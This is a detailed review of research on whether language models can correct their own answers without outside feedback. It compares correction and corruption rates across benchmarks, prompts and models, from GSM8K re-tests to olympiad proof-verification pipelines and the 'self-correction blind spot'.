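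The losses on GSM8K were smaller and harder to interpret. GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers, but it could have spoiled anywhere from 8 to 17, so its correction rate is unknown. The run with labels could not spoil right answers, so its rise from 191 to 195 means exactly four corrections, as Reitich points out. If the review without labels treated the nine initial errors in the same way, it fixed at most four of them in the first round and spoiled between 8 and 12 right answers. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 ran at temperature 1 and its reviews could have differed between runs.

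Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B at temperature 0, with three feedback prompts. With a prompt that began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect," GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round of self-correction and was 90.0% after the second. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. Accuracy fell less with a prompt that just asked the model to verify its answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.0% in both rounds, a loss of one question in 200, which could easily be chance. Llama 2 still fell to 58.0% and then 41.5%. The evidence of harm is much stronger for Llama 2 than for GPT-4-Turbo.

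The researchers' explanation is that a good prompt should already draw out the model's best answer. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem, but it changes the text the model responds to and can lead it to give a worse one.

### A better first prompt

The same paper re-tested one of Self-Refine's successes, constrained generation, in which the model has to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given words. Self-Refine's first prompt showed example word lists with matching sentences but never clearly told the model to use every word. The feedback prompt then asked which words were missing. Any gain could have come from this added information about the task.

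Huang and colleagues added one line to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". With GPT-3.5, the scores for the share of words used were:

| First prompt | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, repeated by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With the added line | 81.8% | 75.1% |

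The new first answer took one call to the model and beat the old revised answer, which took seven. Revising the new answer made it worse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new prompt also asked for a paragraph, and 30 words fit more easily into a paragraph than into the single sentence of the original examples. But it shows that much of the reported gain was available without revision.

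The dialogue task had a similar weakness that the re-test did not cover. The first prompt, printed in the appendix of the Self-Refine paper, lists ten desired traits but describes "interesting" as "The response is not interesting" and "engaging" as "not very engaging". One of its example responses is "That's just the way it is", which scores 17 out of 30 in the feedback prompt. A first prompt that demonstrates a poor answer leaves a lot of room for improvement. Kamoi and colleagues also mark Self-Refine's first prompts as weak.

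### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied most directly, in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They argued that the re-test had used biased prompts and, for some models, too high a temperature. Their own neutral prompts avoided "find problems", "improve", "correct" and "incorrect". They had the model verify whether its response gave the most appropriate answer, explain why, and then answer the original question again.

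One of their examples asks where you can find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field". When told to find problems, it noted that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". Under the neutral prompts it kept "field" because the question mentions tall grass.

They argue that temperature affects the verdict a model reaches when it reviews its answer. A model that gives an 80% probability to keeping a correct answer will always keep it at temperature 0 but will drop it one time in five at temperature 1. Temperature matters less if the model reasons before giving its verdict, because the reasoning largely determines the verdict. GPT-4 tended to reason first, while GPT-3.5 tended to start with the verdict.

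The results partly fit this account. On CommonsenseQA, with first answers held fixed, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose 0.1 points after the neutral review at temperature 0 and fell 2.4 points at temperature 1, while GPT-4 showed no clear trend. But the choice of prompt had a larger effect than temperature. Under the "find problems" prompts, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points even at temperature 0, and 8.8 at temperature 1.

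Across six benchmarks at temperature 0, neutral prompts raised average accuracy by 0.6 points for GPT-4-Turbo, 0.9 for Mistral 7B, 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.1 for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues report these average gains as statistically significant. The "find problems" prompts lowered average accuracy by 5.8 to 11.7 points for every model except Mistral, so their reply largely reproduced the decline they were trying to explain.

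The paper also counted corrections and corruptions separately:

| Model and benchmark | "Find problems" prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions) | 32 corrections, 149 corruptions | 12 corrections, 11 corruptions |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K (200 questions) | 4 corrections, 14 corruptions | 3 corrections, 2 corruptions |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K (1,319 questions) | 51 corrections, 47 corruptions | 26 corrections, 11 corruptions |

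In each of these cases, neutral prompts reduced both corrections and corruptions, but the number of corruptions fell further. The prompts did not make the models better at finding errors. For GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, the correction rate fell from 10.9% to 4.1% and the corruption rate from 16.1% to 1.2%. At its initial accuracy of 75.9%, the model needed a correction rate of 3.7% to offset the remaining corruptions, so its net gain was just one question in 1,221.

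Some of the larger gains may partly reflect poor first answers. On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47%, but the other three models started at 47% to 88%, which suggests a problem with GPT-3.5's first answers. In a separate test of the Qwen 2.5 family, the average gain on three benchmarks was 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 11.7 for the 14-billion one. The paper presents this as a tentative sign that larger models correct themselves better. But the larger model's first answers scored lower (73.7% against 80.6%), so some of its gain may just be recovery from an unusually poor start.

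Another result suggests that a review can give the same gain as a better first prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonsenseQA when the first prompt didn't ask it to explain its reasoning. Adding a review with reasoning before the verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score the model got when the first prompt asked for reasoning. The main comparison also tests revised answers only against first answers, not against a vote among three first answers, so it doesn't show that the extra model calls were worth making.

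The two papers' data conflict less than their titles do. When the prompt presupposed a mistake, most of these models made more correct answers wrong than they fixed. With neutral prompts, they changed few answers and gained about a point on average. The reply therefore shows that a careful prompt can prevent most of the harm, but the remaining benefit is small.

### How far the negative results reach

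The re-test of reasoning covered only three question-answering benchmarks and used short, general feedback prompts. Self-Refine's prompts contained worked examples of criticism for each task, and Chain-of-Verification broke the checking into separate questions. A model that fails when told to "find problems" might still succeed with a more careful procedure. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that self-correction may improve the style or safety of a response, because a model can often tell whether a text is inappropriate even when it can't tell whether an argument is valid.

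Further negative results from other groups weaken the objection about tasks. Kamoi and colleagues, who surveyed work up to May 2024, list such results in code generation, planning and graph coloring, a puzzle in which neighboring points must have different colors. For general tasks, they found no reliable evidence that a model could improve its best first answer through prompting alone. The objection about prompts is harder to dismiss, because failed prompts can't rule out a better one, and the neutral prompts of 2024 removed most of the damage caused by the earlier ones.

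## On which tasks and models does self-correction help?

In recent tests, self-correction helped most when the model could check its answer against explicit rules. Gains were smaller on questions of knowledge and judgment, and some models lost accuracy. The most direct comparison is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on six benchmarks. Each model revised its answers once, at temperature 0 and without outside information. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and "Gemini Pro". The "Gemini Pro" results combine two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the remaining tests.

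### Puzzles with checkable answers

A satisfiability puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and solving it means finding values that meet all of them. Suppose the conditions are "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", "x₂ is true or x₃ is true" and "x₁ is false or x₃ is false". Making x₁ and x₃ true and x₂ false meets the first two conditions but breaks the third. Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false meets all three. Every extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so a solution can be hard to find, but checking a proposed solution takes only a single pass through the list.

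The models attempted 234 such puzzles, then received their own answers back with an instruction to check every condition and correct any errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 at first and 219 after revision. It fixed 42 of its 57 wrong answers (c ≈ 0.74) and spoiled none of the right ones (γ = 0). The table compares the puzzles with the multiple-choice half of BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The rates are calculated from the changes Stav and colleagues report.

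| Model | Puzzles: accuracy | c | γ | BBEH multiple choice: accuracy | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6.2% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
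| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |

On the puzzles, the five models together fixed 212 of 359 wrong answers and changed 7 of 811 right answers to wrong ones. On the BBEH questions, Haiku fixed 51 wrong answers and changed 53 right ones to wrong. Starting from 35% accuracy, it needed to fix 20.4% of its wrong answers to break even, and it fixed 19.6%.

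Differences in prompting may explain part of this contrast. On the puzzles, the model checked and revised its answer in response to a single prompt, whereas on BBEH it wrote a critique in one call and a new answer in the next. The researchers point out that this difference makes corruption rates harder to compare across benchmarks but doesn't affect the comparison of first and revised answers within a benchmark.

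The study also has no baseline that uses the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote. It checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task, but the first puzzle prompt did not tell the model to check every condition before answering. Adding that instruction might have produced some of the gain in a single call. A short program can check these puzzles without error, so they are more useful for testing self-correction than for justifying its use in practice.

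### Harder questions and word games

All five models improved on the open-ended half of BBEH, where the model writes a short answer instead of choosing an option. DeepSeek V3.1 gained the most, rising from 35.3% to 47.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained the least, rising from 80.9% to 82.3%.

All five also improved on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant at the 5% level. Haiku's accuracy on 200 questions rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. After the review, 22 of its 178 wrong answers had become right (12%), and only 5 of its 22 right answers were still right (23%). The revision was therefore not much better than a new guess, and accuracy rose because Haiku had so few right answers to lose.

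The word games have no single right move, so a revision can only replace one plausible choice with another. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word using feedback on earlier guesses, Flash Lite's average score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive revision, but Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

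### What the tasks that benefit have in common

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each of the 23 tasks in BBEH from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain from self-correction was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

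| Task | Reasoning | Checkability | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (matching people to attributes from clues) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (working out who tells the truth) | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Sports questions | 33 | 17 | −2.5 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

Tasks with low ratings on both scales gained little or lost accuracy. For other tasks, the ratings tracked the results less closely. Zebra puzzles and geometric shapes, for example, have similar ratings but opposite results. The correlation between checkability and gain was also weak for two individual models, Mistral Large (0.26) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.13). The two raters mostly agreed, but both are language models and may share biases about what is easy to check. Initial accuracy does not explain the gains, since it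 had almost no correlation with them.

Self-correction can lower accuracy even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so anyone can check a solution by doing the calculation. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, attempt 98 of these puzzles and then apply one round of Self-Refine. It fixed 5 of 15 wrong answers but spoiled 37 of 83 right ones, so accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. Some of the loss may be due to formatting problems. In the same experiment, a method that writes a checklist before revising took o3-mini from 86.7% to 0%, a drop that bad judgment alone is unlikely to explain.

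### Several methods on the same questions

CorrectBench, the benchmark built by Tie and colleagues in 2025, compares different correction methods on the same seven datasets. It covers 11 methods, of which some use only the model, some use search or other tools, and some require fine-tuning. The main comparison averages results over models such as Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These are the percentages of right answers for the methods without tools or fine-tuning:

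| Method | GSM8K | MATH | AQUA | GPQA | CommonsenseQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 86.5 | 75.1 | 61.2 | 18.6 | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 92.0 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 16.5 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 20.0 | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 37.4 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 40.7 | 81.1 | – |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 19.3 | 63.9 | – |

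AQUA contains quantitative reasoning problems, GPQA graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval short Python programming tasks. Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine improved on the standard prompt in almost every case. RCI raised accuracy on AQUA but lowered it on CommonsenseQA and HumanEval.

The paper describes step-by-step prompting as competitive with these methods, but this depends on the dataset. On GSM8K it matched the best of them with a single call. It was 11 points behind Chain-of-Verification on AQUA and 9 points behind Self-Refine on MATH. It scored below the standard prompt on five of the seven datasets.

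The largest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, yet the standard prompt averaged 18.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.5%. Scores this low suggest that many first answers were incomplete or in a form the scoring software couldn't read. A second call that only restated the answer properly would then count as a correction.

A smaller experiment gives the two rates. Tie and colleagues sorted answers from different models into right and wrong ones and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise them with Chain-of-Verification. If Claude treated its own answers in the same way, its accuracy under the standard prompt gives the expected change:

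| Dataset | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Claude's first accuracy | Expected change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 32.3% | +18.8 |
| AQUA | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.3% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.3% | +0.2 |

Only GPQA has enough wrong answers for the revision to make a difference.

CorrectBench does not compare these methods with a vote either. In its analysis of token use on 150 MATH problems, the standard prompt solved 68.5% and used 791 tokens per problem. Chain-of-Verification solved 75.0% but used 2,019 tokens per problem, roughly the number needed for two or three standard answers.

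### Free-form and multiple-choice answers

The answer format also affects how often a model changes its answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested the same questions in free-form and multiple-choice versions. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other was about facts that tend to attract popular misconceptions. Six models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed their answers for up to five rounds.

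Free-form answers improved quickly in the first round or two of self-correction, then leveled off or got worse. Early changes often corrected mistakes, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Models changed their multiple-choice answers much less, mostly keeping both right and wrong ones, and accuracy rose slowly and unsteadily, if at all.

The researchers suggest that free-form answers drift away from the question, while in multiple choice the model rarely switches to an option it initially gave a low probability. The scoring may also contribute to the difference, because software checked the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-form ones and its judgments could change with the wording alone.

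Multiple-choice answers are not always stable. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Haiku changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones on multiple-choice BBEH questions and 24% on open-ended ones. Four of the five models gained more on the open-ended half, but the two halves contain different tasks, so the answer format may not be the cause. The two studies also used different prompts. Rahmani and colleagues told the model only to review its previous responses, while the BBEH prompts included a written critique.

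### What a separate revision adds to reasoning models

A separate review of a reasoning model's answer has to find errors that the model's internal checking missed. Gemini Pro's results suggest that few of these errors are easy to fix. It gained 1.1 to 1.4 points on each half of BBEH and on Humanity's Last Exam. On open-ended BBEH questions, it corrected about 9% of its errors, compared with 22% for DeepSeek V3.1.

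High initial accuracy explains only part of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about two-thirds of the Humanity's Last Exam questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. When it revised its answers, it corrected 17 wrong ones but changed 15 correct ones to wrong.

Other tests of reasoning models, including Liu and Meng's, give similar or worse results. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its first score on most tasks. They class it as a reasoning model because its developers trained it on reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was the exception and improved, but its first answers were suspiciously poor. They scored 63.4% on GSM8K and 19.9% on HumanEval, well below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing unfinished or badly formatted answers.

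Wan and colleagues tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks, including competition mathematics and chess problems. After one round of Self-Refine, average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. In their own method, Self-Thought, the model describes the problem in general terms, listing its variables, constraints and type, and then uses this description to solve the problem again instead of criticizing its answer. Self-Thought raised average accuracy to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

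For o3-mini, Self-Thought matched or beat a majority vote among a similar number of answers. On competition problems, it also beat a version that used the description prompt to answer directly, so a better first prompt does not fully explain the gain. However, each set of competition problems has only 30 questions, so one extra right answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, looked at longer answers, such as law essays, as well as problems with a single right answer. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every criterion. In the self-correction test, a model can revise its answer over up to five turns, counting the first answer as turn one, and decides for itself when to stop. In the guided test, it learns after each turn which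 criteria it has failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed:

| Model | First answer | After self-correction | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points from self-correction. The strict pass rule can hide partial improvement, since an answer that goes from meeting four of ten criteria to meeting eight still fails. But DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve on individual criteria either. In its first revision, it fixed about 3% of the criteria it had failed and failed about 6% of those it had met. It also reasoned less after the first turn, using about 70% fewer tokens, and mostly confirmed its earlier answer.

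Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0, although neither improved much in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern.

The guided results don't measure self-correction, because the feedback comes from the checklist. In another test, Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking the failed criteria, and its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%. They conclude that models can often repair an answer but can't identify what needs repair. That is plausible, but most of the checklists were written from reference answers, so they may also reveal part of the solution. The model didn't have the checklist when it wrote its first answer, so the comparison favors the revision.

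### Models that check their own proofs

Some of the strongest results for self-correction come from mathematical proofs, which need a lot of reasoning and which a reader can check step by step. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system in which one model both writes and checks a proof, without search, code or other tools:

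1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. In a separate call, it acts as a verifier and lists every problem it finds. It has to distinguish critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification, and it must not try to fix either.
4. An optional further call removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof using the list, and the process returns to step 3.
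6. The system accepts a proof that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on competition problems, had previously tested the same models by letting each write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. MathArena also ran the system on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, where it scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

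The comparison with 32 solutions is stronger than one with a single answer, but it may still be unfair because Huang and Yang ran their procedure repeatedly until it produced a solution and do not report how many runs this took. They report that two of the Gemini solutions first relied on short hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, and that solving the same problems without hints needed more computation.

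Unlike a "check your answer" prompt, the system has a verifier that lists specific faults and a reviser that can reject them. Step 2 also gives the model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call and almost always reached that limit on its first attempt, so part of the gain comes from continuing unfinished work.

Repeated checking also helps catch errors. If a verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time and its checks are independent, it will miss the error five times in a row only 0.2% of the time. However, repeated checking also rejects more good proofs. A verifier that wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. In practice the checks are not fully independent, because the same model runs all of them and may overlook the same mistake each time.

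Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They solved this by first training a model to predict whether experts would score a proof as complete, slightly flawed or wrong. They also rewarded it for naming only real faults, since it could otherwise give the right score for an invented reason. They then trained the proof-writing model to judge its own work by the same standard.

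This training changes the model's parameters, so it is not post-hoc correction. The same is true of SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers. After training, however, DeepSeekMath-V2 can correct its proofs without changing its parameters. On problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, average proof quality rose as the researchers allowed more attempts, up to eight. The model's own verifier measured that improvement, but human experts graded the contest results.

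For the contests, the system used far more computation. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the critiques, and wrote 512 revised versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, which is about 8,000 revisions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof, so a user would have had some warning that the answer was unreliable.

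## Why do models miss errors they could repair?

To revise a wrong answer deliberately, a model has to detect that there is an error, locate it and repair it. Tests of these abilities in isolation suggest that models are often better at repairing an error than at finding it. Models also treat the same error differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Much of this evidence comes from errors that researchers inserted, and the results are less clear for errors that models make themselves.

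### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 worked solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. For four of the five, people without special training marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five language models then had to identify the first mistake in each solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right. PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, got about 25%. Asking about each step separately caught more mistakes but produced more false alarms on error-free solutions.

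To test repair alone, the researchers supplied the location of the first wrong step. The software deleted that step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let the model finish from there. For comparison, the researchers also ran this procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
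|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Giving models the true location of a mistake raised the correction rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. It could also make right answers wrong, because some of them came from faulty reasoning. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. They also simulated error finders of different accuracy. On most tasks, once the finder was right 60–70% of the time, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers made wrong. None of the five models was that accurate overall.

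However, PaLM 2 still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers on every task. Besides giving the model the location of the error, the procedure deleted the faulty step, which removed text that might have led the model to repeat its mistake. In ordinary self-correction, that text stays in the prompt.

### Do stronger models make harder errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, published in January, measured detection and repair on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The tests covered only the answers that each model had got wrong:

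| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected as wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Corrected in one review | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Corrected with a location hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

The strongest model had the lowest correction rate, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". The proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models more often make arithmetic mistakes, which they can fix when they review their answers.

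The result for a single review is too weak to establish this, because it is based on only 30 DeepSeek errors, of which the model corrected five. If DeepSeek corrected errors at the same rate as the other two models combined (28%), it would make five or fewer corrections about 12% of the time. The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but those rounds included only answers already known to be wrong. They show that the weaker models often succeed on another attempt, not that they notice their errors.

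The evidence on depth is even weaker. Each model classified its own errors, and the percentages reported for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) can't be shares of all 30, though they match counts of four, three and two out of nine.

We would expect some difference of this kind, because a model that solves 94% of the problems has already solved most of the easy ones. Testing whether strong models are also worse at correcting would require giving all the models the same wrong solutions.

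The detection figures also need care. Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it detected, so a model can apparently repair an answer just by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong, since Li does not report how often it rejected right ones. Li never scored location. The hints came from the models' own guesses, so the lower correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude don't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location. (Li's abstract says that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek did slightly better with them.)

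### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these cases by putting the same wrong text in two places. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show which parts are the user's and which are the model's. In the external version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the internal version, the wrong answer is in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's answer but ends its own turn without commenting on the error.

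The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy in the internal version)/(accuracy in the external version)

A model that is right 60% of the time in the external version and 21% in the internal one has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

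Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui argues that the blind spot arises because the models saw few examples of self-correction during fine-tuning. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mathematical and almost none of the examples were. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

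The large gap applies to inserted errors, many of which the models would not have made themselves. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Changing the apparent author did not help with the rest, possibly because the models lacked the knowledge to catch them.

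The two versions differ in both apparent author and whether the model has to start a new reply. In the internal version the answer already looks complete, so the model is likely to stop, whereas the external version requires a new reply, which gives the model a chance to work the problem out. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two factors. "Wait" may help partly because it makes stopping unlikely. The confound limits what the blind spot can explain about post-hoc correction, where the model has to respond to a separate review prompt.

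Some evidence suggests that the role markers themselves matter. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tsui shifted the activations for an error in the model's own output toward those for the same error in a user message, and the models corrected more errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

Reasoning models do not always recover from an inserted error. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct conclusions that two small reasoning models had reached on competition problems and removed the sentences that stated the answer. They then put the remaining text at the start of the model's reasoning, either unchanged or with any other mentions of the answer altered by 1 or 10. The alteration lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1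 and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3 8B. The DeepSeek model wrote only 18% more tokens after the altered text than after the unchanged text, so it probably rarely reworked the whole problem.

### Changing the label on an error

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into the model's reasoning and kept the cases in which the model did not correct it unprompted. In every version of the experiment, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning, so it could not just stop. In all but the baseline, the prompt first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

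The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, mostly with 30 problems each. In ten, at least one relabeled copy made the model explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone does not explain this, because for Qwen 2.5 72B, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance.

Rejecting the claim and getting the right answer turned out to be quite different things. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic:

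| Where the claim appears again | Claim explicitly rejected | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (audit only) | 0% | 70.0% |
| User message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator output | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| System memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final answers is statistically significant. In the baseline, the model usually worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Relabeling therefore made errors more visible, which may help someone reading the reasoning, but the experiment does not show that it made answers more accurate.

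The label on a message matters as well as its apparent author. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected the claim in 17% of cases in the baseline and in 70% when the copy appeared in a system message labeled "memory". With a nonsense label on the same system message, the rate was 30%, no better than the 33% with plain brackets and no role.

In a further test, the source of a false claim did have a large effect on Qwen's answers. On arithmetic problems it had solved correctly, Qwen adopted the false claim about 83% of the time when it came from its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside.

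### A mathematical account

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) treat an error as a small disturbance of the model's internal state. For each token t, a matrix Jₜ describes how a change in the state before the token affects the state after it. Multiplying these matrices gives F, which maps an early disturbance to its effect at the end of the text. If F's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes disturbances die out.

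The paper states that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ ≥ 1. It also states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds

κ* = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

These results assume that the matrices Jₜ are bounded, that F has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth update. The last assumption is doubtful because in a transformer, the standard design for language models, such updates run from layer to layer, not from token to token.

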